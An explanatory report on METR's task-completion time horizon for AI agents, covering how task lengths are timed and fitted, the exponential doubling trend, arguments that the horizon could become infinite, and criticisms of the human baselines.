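# Task-completion time horizon as an unbounded capability scale

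## What the time horizon measures

The task-completion time horizon measures what AI agents can do, expressed as a length of human working time. An AI agent here is a language model together with a program that lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and continue until it submits an answer. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure was attractive largely because hours have no maximum, while percentage scores had become a poor way to track progress over several years.

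### Why percentage scores do not join up

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. That score cannot pass 100%, and it stops being informative once all the leading models solve nearly everything. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated and write a harder one. But a score of 40% on the new test has no fixed relation to a score of 95% on the old one, so the two series cannot form a single line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates this with a chart of many benchmarks over time. Someone looking at the speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have roughly predicted those of 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading-comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

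Percentages can also mislead well below the maximum. In a footnote to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the new measure, METR pointed to tests whose questions cluster at a few difficulty levels and tests with some impossible questions. If half of a test is trivial and the other half very hard, a model's score stays near 50% through a long period of real improvement and then jumps. If some questions have no correct answer, the true maximum is below 100% by an unknown amount.

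In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues wanted to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, early 2025). No single benchmark was easy enough for the older model and hard enough for the newer. Some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, were also filtered against the best models of the day, which biases any comparison with people. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested whether progress had sped up, its analysis was also limited by the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases.

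### From timed tasks to a single number

Any task a person can finish takes some amount of time, whether it is picking the right file from a list or speeding up a trading simulator, so human time can place tasks from unrelated tests on one scale. METR turned this idea into a measurement. In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed rating AI systems by the length of time over which they outperform most human experts at most tasks. They also cite similar concepts in earlier reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

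Measuring a time horizon starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks ranging from very short to very long. Each task has written instructions, starting files if needed, and a program that scores the result. Skilled people then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR calls each timed attempt a baseline and the person making it a baseliner. For most tasks, it defines the task length as the geometric mean of the successful baseline times. In this report, "task length" always means this human time.

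Next, the agents attempt the same tasks with the same tools. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or failure. Many tasks allow only those two outcomes. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a threshold to represent human performance, such as the target score that the baseliners had been trying to reach. When they used the graded scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly two hours instead of about one. They think the higher figure is an overstatement, because on most tasks averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time.

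The last step is to fit a curve for each agent that gives its chance of success as a function of task length. The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that falls from near 1 on very short tasks towards 0 on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% horizon and s is the slope. Kwa and colleagues write the same relation without fixing the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the bracket is the number of doublings between the task length and the horizon, which makes the slope easier to interpret. The slope is how much the agent's log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), fall each time task length doubles. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

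An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has about a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task, because the task is two doublings shorter than the horizon and the log-odds are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is about 23%. The chance is about 65% for a one-hour task and 35% for a four-hour task. A second agent with the same horizon but a slope of 1.2 would succeed on about 92% of the 30-minute tasks and 8% of the eight-hour ones. The two agents have the same horizon at 50% success but different horizons at 80% success, which METR also publishes.

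Fitting means finding the values of h and s that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to tasks that resemble one another. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so sixteen variants of one puzzle together count as much as four separate tasks.

The procedure borrows from item-response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of examinees together from right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues estimate only ability, and measure each task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. Each agent's horizon is therefore in minutes or hours, and adding a new model does not change earlier results.

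The formula makes a strong assumption, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from one minute to two must therefore add as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. The data support this fairly well. Across the models in the paper, average success falls steadily with the logarithm of task length, with an R² of about 0.8 (a value of 1 would mean that length alone determined the success rate). But even after allowing for length, models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, so some of the remaining variation comes from other features of the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the assumed relation close to correct over most of the range, but not between about 2 and 30 minutes, where extra human time adds very little difficulty for an AI.

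The 50% success probability at an agent's horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks it consistently completes and tasks it consistently fails, rather than an even chance on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its running results, has figures for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, this agent succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent after a failure may therefore help on the mixed third, but is unlikely to help much on the tasks where it failed every time.

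### The original suite of 170 tasks

Kwa and colleagues built their suite from three sets of tasks, which together take humans from one second to 30 hours to complete, a range of about seventeen doublings.

- **SWAA** (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. A typical one asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Others ask the model to complete a word of code, do simple arithmetic or decide which team in a company should look into an alert.
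- **HCAST** (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks of one minute to 30 hours, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, the agent has to work out the rules for converting one data format to another from examples and write a script that applies them.
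- **RE-Bench** has seven machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. In one, the agent has to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. In another, it has to repair a language model whose internal word representations someone has scrambled.

The researchers say that ten minutes is enough for the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, and that about an hour is the shortest a task can be and still stand alone as economically relevant work. A program scores every task in the suite, which makes thousands of runs practical but limits the suite to work whose success a program can check.

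METR added SWAA last, to extend the record back to older models. It had first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. The horizon seemed to double about every six months, but the error bars were very wide, and the estimated doubling time dropped to about three months when the researchers kept only the 2024 models. They needed tasks that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could sometimes solve, and HCAST had nothing much shorter than a minute. They wrote the SWAA tasks without running any models on them, so that they could not pick questions to suit a trend, and then dropped five that more than one baseliner had failed.

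The average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report for each set show how little any of the three could have done alone.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | – | 65% | 40% |

SWAA separates the first three models and is then saturated. HCAST does not distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-3.5, and every model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table scores zero on RE-Bench. The percentage scores therefore form three short series that barely overlap. Using human time as the common scale puts all the models on one line. However, few tasks fall between SWAA's longest and HCAST's shortest, and success rates drop abruptly from one set to the other, so a horizon of around a minute is based on little evidence. GPT-2 could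 not run in METR's agent program, so the researchers entered zeros for it on the longer tasks. This was a safe guess because the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero there, and removing the zeros hardly changed the results.

### The result of March 2025

METR then plotted each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, about five minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and about 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model at the time of the announcement. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which means the horizon grew exponentially, and it had doubled about every seven months for six years. The endpoints alone give a similar rate, since growing from two seconds to 56 minutes in six years takes between ten and eleven doublings, or one roughly every seven months.

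The current version of the paper includes o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes. It estimates a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Later estimates are shorter. METR (2026) used a larger task suite and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. That estimate predates a correction to the fitting.

Kwa and colleagues trust the rate of growth more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time can vary greatly in difficulty for models, so a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Such an error shifts the whole trend line up or down but barely changes its slope. METR calculated in its announcement that if all the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach any given length would move by only about two years, since a factor of ten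 is a little over three doublings.

The forecast that drew the most attention was that the 50% horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029 if the trend continued. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide, but it covers only noise in the data and choices in the analysis. It leaves out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will hold and whether results on these tasks carry over to real work.

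### Two common misreadings

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, MIT Technology Review was saying people had often misinterpreted the original plot. METR's FAQ addresses the two mistakes that matter most for interpreting the time horizon.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take human baseliners, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial, and partly because they have less to look up. An agent that finishes an eight-hour task in forty minutes has still completed an eight-hour task. Running for two days and then failing shows nothing about an agent's horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour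 mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

An agent with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the two-hour tasks in the suite, and the suite covers a small part of human work, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do whatever a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent can solve every HCAST task by typing text into a command line. In a 2025 example from Second Thoughts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often handle a 50-minute programming task but was almost completely unable to solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, many of which take a person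 a few minutes. When METR's chart reached sixteen hours in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this did not mean the model could do most things that people do in sixteen hours. He gave the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. He reported no test of the model on films, so the example is not evidence that it would fail. His objection still holds, because no run on METR's suite could show that the model would succeed.

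The human times behind the time horizon come from skilled baseliners, who have about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior context for each task. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, starting from written instructions that contain everything needed. Someone who has worked on the same code for years may need far less time for the same task, and much of that person's daily work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

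## Whether a scale in human time can be unbounded

People who call the time horizon unbounded may mean any of three things. The first is that the number has no maximum, which is true by definition because a horizon can be any positive number of hours. The other two are not true by definition. One is that tasks exist at every length, so testers can always find something hard enough for the next model. The other is that a doubling is the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale, so a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart shows steady progress.

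The fitted curve gives a horizon for any agent that fails some of the longer tasks, even when that horizon lies beyond the longest task in the suite. But Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring a horizon accurately requires many tasks of about that length, which the agent completes at about the chosen success rate. For a 50% horizon of one month, testers need many month-long tasks that the agent fails about half the time. The longest task in the original suite took 30 hours. The lack of longer tasks also affects the claim about doublings. Statistical tests such as Fithian's can only cover lengths for which tasks exist, so they cannot show whether going from one year to two is as large a step as going from one hour to two.

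### What makes a long task one task

Testers could easily make tasks of any length by stringing short ones together. To prevent this, METR requires each task to be a coherent, self-contained piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. METR therefore excludes a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. It also excludes a search of ten million words for a single fact, because many parallel calls to a model could each search part of the text.

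Without the rule, a thousand one-hour problems would count as a thousand-hour task, even though an agent could solve them all without keeping track of anything for more than an hour. The task would be a strict test of reliability on one-hour problems. If an agent had to solve all thousand to pass, and its errors were independent, a 99% chance on each problem would let it pass about once in 23,000 attempts. To pass half the time, it would need a 99.93% chance on each.

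The rule does not settle how much long work is coherent in this sense. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took up the question in February 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She argued that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer:

- **One hour.** Several people could hardly share the job of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on everything the previous steps revealed.
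- **Eight hours.** A simple browser game has separate parts, but they affect one another constantly. Someone writing the game logic finds that it needs to know how the graphics work. One person working alone for a day is probably the fastest way to do it.
- **One month.** A team can write a design document and divide the work. In an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory panel.
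- **Several years.** Teams nearly always split such projects into milestones and work on many parts at once.

Cotra suspected that most software projects of many person-months are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. Her one possible exception was a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. If she is right, coherent tasks become scarce somewhere above a few weeks, however much testers spend on making them.

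Cotra expected the best agents to have horizons of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of 2026, and she wondered whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down once tasks take several full-time weeks. In the extreme case, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some copies would spend their 80 hours dividing up the project and others would do the parts, relying on good records so that no single agent had to remember the whole. Cotra thought this probably would not work completely, because dividing a six-month project so that no agent needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and planning than human teams do, so she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

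She already had examples of agents doing jobs that would take one person weeks or months. They had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game. The results were imperfect, but she concluded that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. That conclusion is less secure than a measurement from METR's suite, because it is based on a few selected successes and doesn't account for how often agents fail at similar projects.

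A colleague of Cotra's proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need alone. The two are nearly the same for tasks between one second and about 20 hours, the range of METR's suite, but they can differ greatly for longer work. Suppose one project would take a team one month or a single person six months, and a harder one would take a team two months or a single person three years. An agent that progressed from the first to the second would have doubled its horizon in team time but increased it sixfold in solo time. If team time is the better guide to difficulty, steady progress would look like an acceleration on METR's chart. Cotra thought this acceleration might be about to begin.

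### What a three-year horizon would mean

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, was also cautious, calling speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught" in a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January. METR has not defined very precisely the wider population of tasks that its suite is meant to represent, so researchers could extend the suite to longer work in several reasonable ways and get quite different trends.

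Kwa also pointed out that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. He said that because no task involves a continuing exchange with a human, a three-year horizon would not mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project, either with the same feedback from a manager or with none.

These doubts affect METR's best-known forecast, which is for a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees begin to finish their onboarding at about that point. An AI that could do month-long tasks might be able to learn the background to a job as an employee does. But METR designs its tasks to need very little background, so an agent could reach a one-month horizon on them without showing that it can learn how a company works.

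### The argument that the horizon must become infinite

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues briefly argue that the time horizon must become infinite on a particular date if anyone ever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that can do any intellectual work that people can. They suppose that an AGI can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 50%. Its success rate then never falls below 50%, however long the task, so it has no finite 50% horizon. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than the exponential trend.

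The formula for the success curve shows how a finite improvement can make the horizon infinite. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 succeeds on about 98% of one-minute tasks. Suppose developers keep that success rate the same but halve the slope, so that success declines half as fast with task length. The horizon rises from 120 minutes to 120², or 14,400 minutes, which is six 40-hour weeks. Halving the slope again gives 120⁴ minutes, or more than 1,700 working years. At a slope of zero, the agent succeeds on 98% of tasks at every length and the horizon is infinite. The agent still fails one task in fifty, so an infinite horizon would not make a system arbitrarily capable, as Kwa and colleagues also note.

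AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, also argues that extra length should add little difficulty once an AI has the skills that long tasks require. People do not seem to have horizons in the way AI agents do, according to the post. Good programmers can write both short and long programs, and poor ones write both badly. People manage long projects by dividing them into stages and using general abilities such as planning, remembering, learning new skills and recovering from setbacks. The group therefore expects that extending an AI's horizon from one second to one day requires more new skills than extending it from one year to 100,000 years, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

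By METR's formal definition, the people in its experiments had a horizon of about one hour, because many gave up on longer tasks. AI Futures Project attributes this to their unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. That is plausible, but it means that the claim that people, unlike AI models, have no horizon rests on everyday observation rather than on METR's measurements.

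In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland, who makes many of the group's timeline forecasts, argued that some future AI will be very likely to finish almost any task faster than the best human in the world. Its success rate would then be close to 100% at every task length. He also thinks that a system able to do 100-year tasks would need few extra skills to do 500-year tasks, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. In the group's first model, he gave a 45% weight to exponential growth in time horizon, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. He now gives 90% to faster-than-exponential growth.

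### Testing the argument

The argument depends on an AI passing at least half the tasks at every length, and being better than people does not guarantee this. If skilled people succeed at only one in ten of some class of ten-year projects, an AI could succeed twice as often and still have a 50% horizon below ten years. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, raised a version of this problem. METR takes task lengths from successful attempts only. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and does it in an hour, while an AI succeeds 30% of the time. METR's method would put the AI's horizon on such tasks below one hour, even though almost everyone fails them.

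Lifland agreed that the definition has this unintuitive feature. He would prefer to define a task's length as the time a typical worker would need if they always finished eventually, since with unlimited time a person could try every possible strategy. This would preserve the argument, but long task lengths would then be hypothetical rather than measured. Lifland also said that few people had failed METR's tasks in practice, but Kwa and colleagues report that only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR says that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

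Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it could double at a steady rate until shortly before then and jump. Lifland considers a sudden jump unlikely. He expects agents to improve gradually at long tasks, which would flatten their success curves before the horizon becomes infinite. Researchers can check this prediction against METR's data, and Lifland acknowledged that the flattening did not seem to have started.

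The argument also does not determine a date. In a simple version of faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The doubling times then form a geometric series with the finite sum T/(1 − r), where T is the time taken by the first doubling and r is the fraction. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes seven months.

| Each doubling takes this fraction of the previous one | Time for the tenth doubling | Time until the horizon is infinite |
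|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 7 months | never |
| 0.99 | 6.4 months | 58 years |
| 0.95 | 4.4 months | 12 years |
| 0.9 | 2.7 months | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 10 hours | 14 months |

Lifland said the group's first model used 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the newer model, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be relative to each other, without looking at what this implied for the forecast, and chose a value that roughly matched. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but this felt slightly like cheating to him because his belief in eventual acceleration does not depend much on the trend so far. Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and have the horizon become infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this problem unavoidable for now. Kwa, writing for METR, accepted that there is a good argument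 for an infinite horizon but said there is little data on how growth would accelerate. He noted that this one setting can move the Lifland group's forecast for the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

The newer model also tracks doublings of the time horizon by growth in effective compute instead of by time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. Lifland expects growth in investment and computing power to slow within a few years if AGI does not arrive first. The horizon's growth could then accelerate relative to effective compute without accelerating from year to year.

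In METR's early data, Kwa and colleagues found that an ordinary exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and early 2025 very well (R² of at least 0.96), while straight lines and hyperbolas fitted poorly. A hyperbola is a natural test of the argument because it reaches infinity on a definite date. But in its simplest form each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the last row of the table, which is a much faster acceleration than Lifland proposes. Its poor fit is therefore strong evidence against that curve but only weak evidence against a factor of 0.95. Kwa and colleagues also considered a gentler alternative, the double exponential, which is almost identical to an exponential when its extra term is small. But they thought that with only twelve leading models, curves with more parameters would probably fit noise.

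Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) takes a position between the two, predicting that faster-than-exponential growth will eventually matter a great deal but won't shorten doubling times very much before models reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability. One reason it gives is that the horizon had already doubled many times without its growth accelerating aggressively.

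The infinite-horizon argument is also a poor reason to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who once thought a one-month horizon was enough for AGI, but now thinks AGI requires an infinite one, has moved the target further away. An earlier date requires a cause of faster progress, such as long tasks requiring few new skills or AI systems speeding up AI research, and the definition of the horizon doesn't provide one.

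### Tasks that no person can finish

METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts, so a task that nobody has completed has no measured length and no place on the scale, even if it is far harder than anything in the suite. METR can estimate how long an untimed task would take, but only by assuming that some person could finish it.

Tasks that people rarely finish are also hard to place on the scale. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. Counting only his successful attempt would make it a seven-year task. Few mathematicians could have done it in seven years, or in a lifetime, so that figure greatly understates the difficulty. METR notes that its task lengths would increase if it treated each failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted. This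 correction would help where some people succeed, but it cannot give a definite length to a task on which everyone fails.

A human career sets another limit. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, only about twelve doublings above the sixteen hours that METR's chart reached in May 2026. At one doubling every seven months, the trend would pass that limit in a little over seven years. Longer projects need several people, and they can count as single tasks only if nobody can easily divide them. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's range for the horizon an AI would need to match the best human programmers nonetheless extended to 1,200 years. The upper end allowed for the possibility that METR's tasks are so much easier than real work that an AI would need such a score to handle real projects of a few months. No one could time a person on a 1,200-year task, so a horizon of that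 length could only be an extrapolation.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligent AI would be a finite system, so its horizon would keep rising through thousands of years without ever being infinite. People might struggle to measure that horizon, the reader argued, just as they cannot tell a chess engine rated 3300 from one rated 3700, but it would still exist. However, chess ratings continue above the human range because engines can play each other, whereas task lengths come only from people. If researchers had instead rated each engine by how long a grandmaster needed to think about each move to beat it, the rating would have risen for years and become infinite once no amount of thinking was enough. It could not have distinguished between the stronger engines that followed.

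## How people are timed on the tasks

Task lengths come only from timing people, so every horizon depends on whom METR timed, what it asked them to do and how it combined their times into one figure. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 timed attempts, or baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks; they averaged about four and a half hours each and account for nearly all the total time. The other 249 were on SWAA questions, which take seconds.

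### Three timing procedures

David Rein and colleagues timed people on the HCAST tasks and described the work in 2025. In total, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each, according to *Against the METR graph*, in which Nathan Witkin cites figures from their paper. The researchers recruited participants mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. Participants typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

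The HCAST baseliners worked in the same computer environment as the agents and tried to reach a target score. METR recorded their screens and voices so reviewers could check for cheating, and discarded attempts in which someone used forbidden AI tools. It paid people by the hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest on a task.

For RE-Bench, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues drew on the same pool of people in 2024 but gave them a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. All seven tasks therefore have a length of eight hours. The pass mark for agents is the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours, so a harder problem lowers the pass mark instead of lengthening the task. Participants could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark.

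SWAA needed more precise timing because METR's usual setup adds anywhere from a few seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt, too much to time a two-second question accurately. METR employees with relevant expertise answered the questions in a custom web app, which started the clock after they had read the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. METR collected four baselines for each multiple-choice question and three for each fill-in question.

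People passed 236 of the 249 SWAA attempts, or 95%. The rate for longer tasks is less clear. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%, but in an appendix they give the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone, or 62%. The higher figure probably better reflects how often people finish, because those attempting RE-Bench tasks had no target to reach.

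### From several times to one length

METR averages people's times on a task using the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. With such times, a few very slow people pull the ordinary average well above what is typical. For example, if three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3 hours 40 minutes, but the geometric mean (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8) is about 2 hours 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. METR estimates that the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% greater.

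Leaving out the failed attempts is harder to justify. Kwa and colleagues' practical reason is that including them would take many more baselines, to estimate how people's chance of success on each task grows with the time they spend. They also wanted to exclude failures that have no equivalent in an AI agent. Many people lacked the expertise for a particular task or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme encouraged people who were stuck to guess quickly and move on to another task, because they could expect to earn more that way.

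The people who finish a difficult task are often the ones who are fastest at it. If four people finish in about five hours and six others give up after seven, METR counts it as a five-hour task, although most people would need longer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. They are therefore less confident in those tasks' lengths, and think they may be underestimating both agents' horizons and how quickly those horizons grow.

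When METR has no successful baseline for a task, it estimates how long the task takes a person. Someone, often a staff member, had completed each task at least once to confirm that it was possible, but not always under proper timing conditions. The researchers used the length of those trial runs, along with baselines from similar tasks, to estimate times for 21 HCAST tasks in the original suite. Fithian finds that 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, and that the typical task has about four human attempts. For that suite, METR also revised the human time estimates of 26 existing tasks.

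Even a successful baseline includes time that has little to do with a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Extra reading time makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for an AI. This may partly explain why Fithian found that extra human time adds so little difficulty on tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes.

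### Comparing agents with people who give up

Kwa and colleagues applied METR's formula to the human baseliners and calculated a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, this figure would have meant that in early 2025 the best models were less than seven months from overtaking skilled people. The researchers consider it artificially low because the incentives caused many of the baseliners' failures.

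The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* rates each model by the longest task length at which it is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. It argues that people also fail long tasks more often than short ones, so reaching a fixed 50% threshold on a long task requires an AI to be more reliable than people are. On the post's measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would match people at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

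That is a reasonable objection to a fixed threshold, but the new measure depends heavily on the human baselines, which are the weakest part of METR's data. It is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. If the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a small change in either can move the crossing point by years of task length. If the baseliners had persisted longer, their curve would have fallen more slowly and the crossing point would have been much lower. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the same writer agreed that the current horizons are quite sensitive to the baselines and that METR needs better ones. The predicted date for matching people was more stable, moving only from early to late 2026 when the writer assumed stronger human performance.

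### Newcomers and maintainers

Baseliners start each task without background, as a new hire would. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using real problems from the code METR wrote for its own analysis. They compared the repository's maintainers, who knew the code well, with contractors from the baseliner pool. The maintainers graded all the solutions by hand. A score of 1 meant they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 meant it had only minor flaws, and 0.25 meant someone had to correct it first.

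| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step that failed because of a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Runs not reweighted in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of a problem with two unrelated parts | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Simple comments to add to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

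The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. The smallest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor had still not produced an acceptable solution after 113 minutes. If newcomers took 12 times as long on every task in the suite, a two-hour horizon would correspond to about ten minutes of a maintainer's time. The gap on the suite should be smaller, since METR designs most of its tasks to require little background. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because there are only four comparisons, each apparently based on one contractor.

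The researchers then ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the same repository. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but much too low for the maintainers' times. The clearest case is the job involving comments in ten files, which no agent completed in about 30 runs. The o1 agent failed all eight of its attempts. It had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so with a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, it should complete about 86% of five-minute tasks but only about 32% of 93-minute ones.

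The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and had to look up what a program or a statistical method was. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. A newcomer's time therefore predicted the agents' results better, even though newcomers and agents struggled for different reasons.

Baseliners' lack of background may also distort times more on short tasks than on long ones. Kwa and colleagues timed baseliners on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Its annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. If this pattern holds generally, the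 choice between newcomers and experienced staff changes the growth rate as well as the horizons. The annotators' estimates make short tasks look shorter, which lowers the horizons of older models and makes progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is one reason horizons seemed to double faster on SWE-bench Verified than on their own suite.

### Criticism of the sample

Witkin considers the human timings the most serious weakness in METR's work. He calculates that the original study had about three successful baselines per HCAST task, probably fewer for the hardest tasks, and that the same people did many of them. Nearly all the people timed came from one social network. He argues that nobody can generalise from such a small and biased group to all software engineers, let alone to everyone. He also objects that hourly pay rewards people for working slowly.

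METR's January 2026 list of limitations covers the small number of baselines, though it does not name Witkin. Kwa writes that the researchers did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result, because timing people is very expensive. To check whether the small samples mattered, they multiplied every task's length by a random factor, drawn from the actual variation among baselines, and recalculated the trend, which barely changed. Individual task lengths may be far too high or too low, but these errors mostly cancel out over more than a hundred tasks.

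The second half of Witkin's criticism is stronger, because timing more people would not correct an error that all the baseliners share. People recruited through METR's contacts may be systematically faster than other professionals. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the task lengths too short. METR adds that the very best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. Witkin is right that the times do not represent software engineers in general. But METR claims only to have timed skilled professionals, and a constant error in their speed would not change the doubling time.

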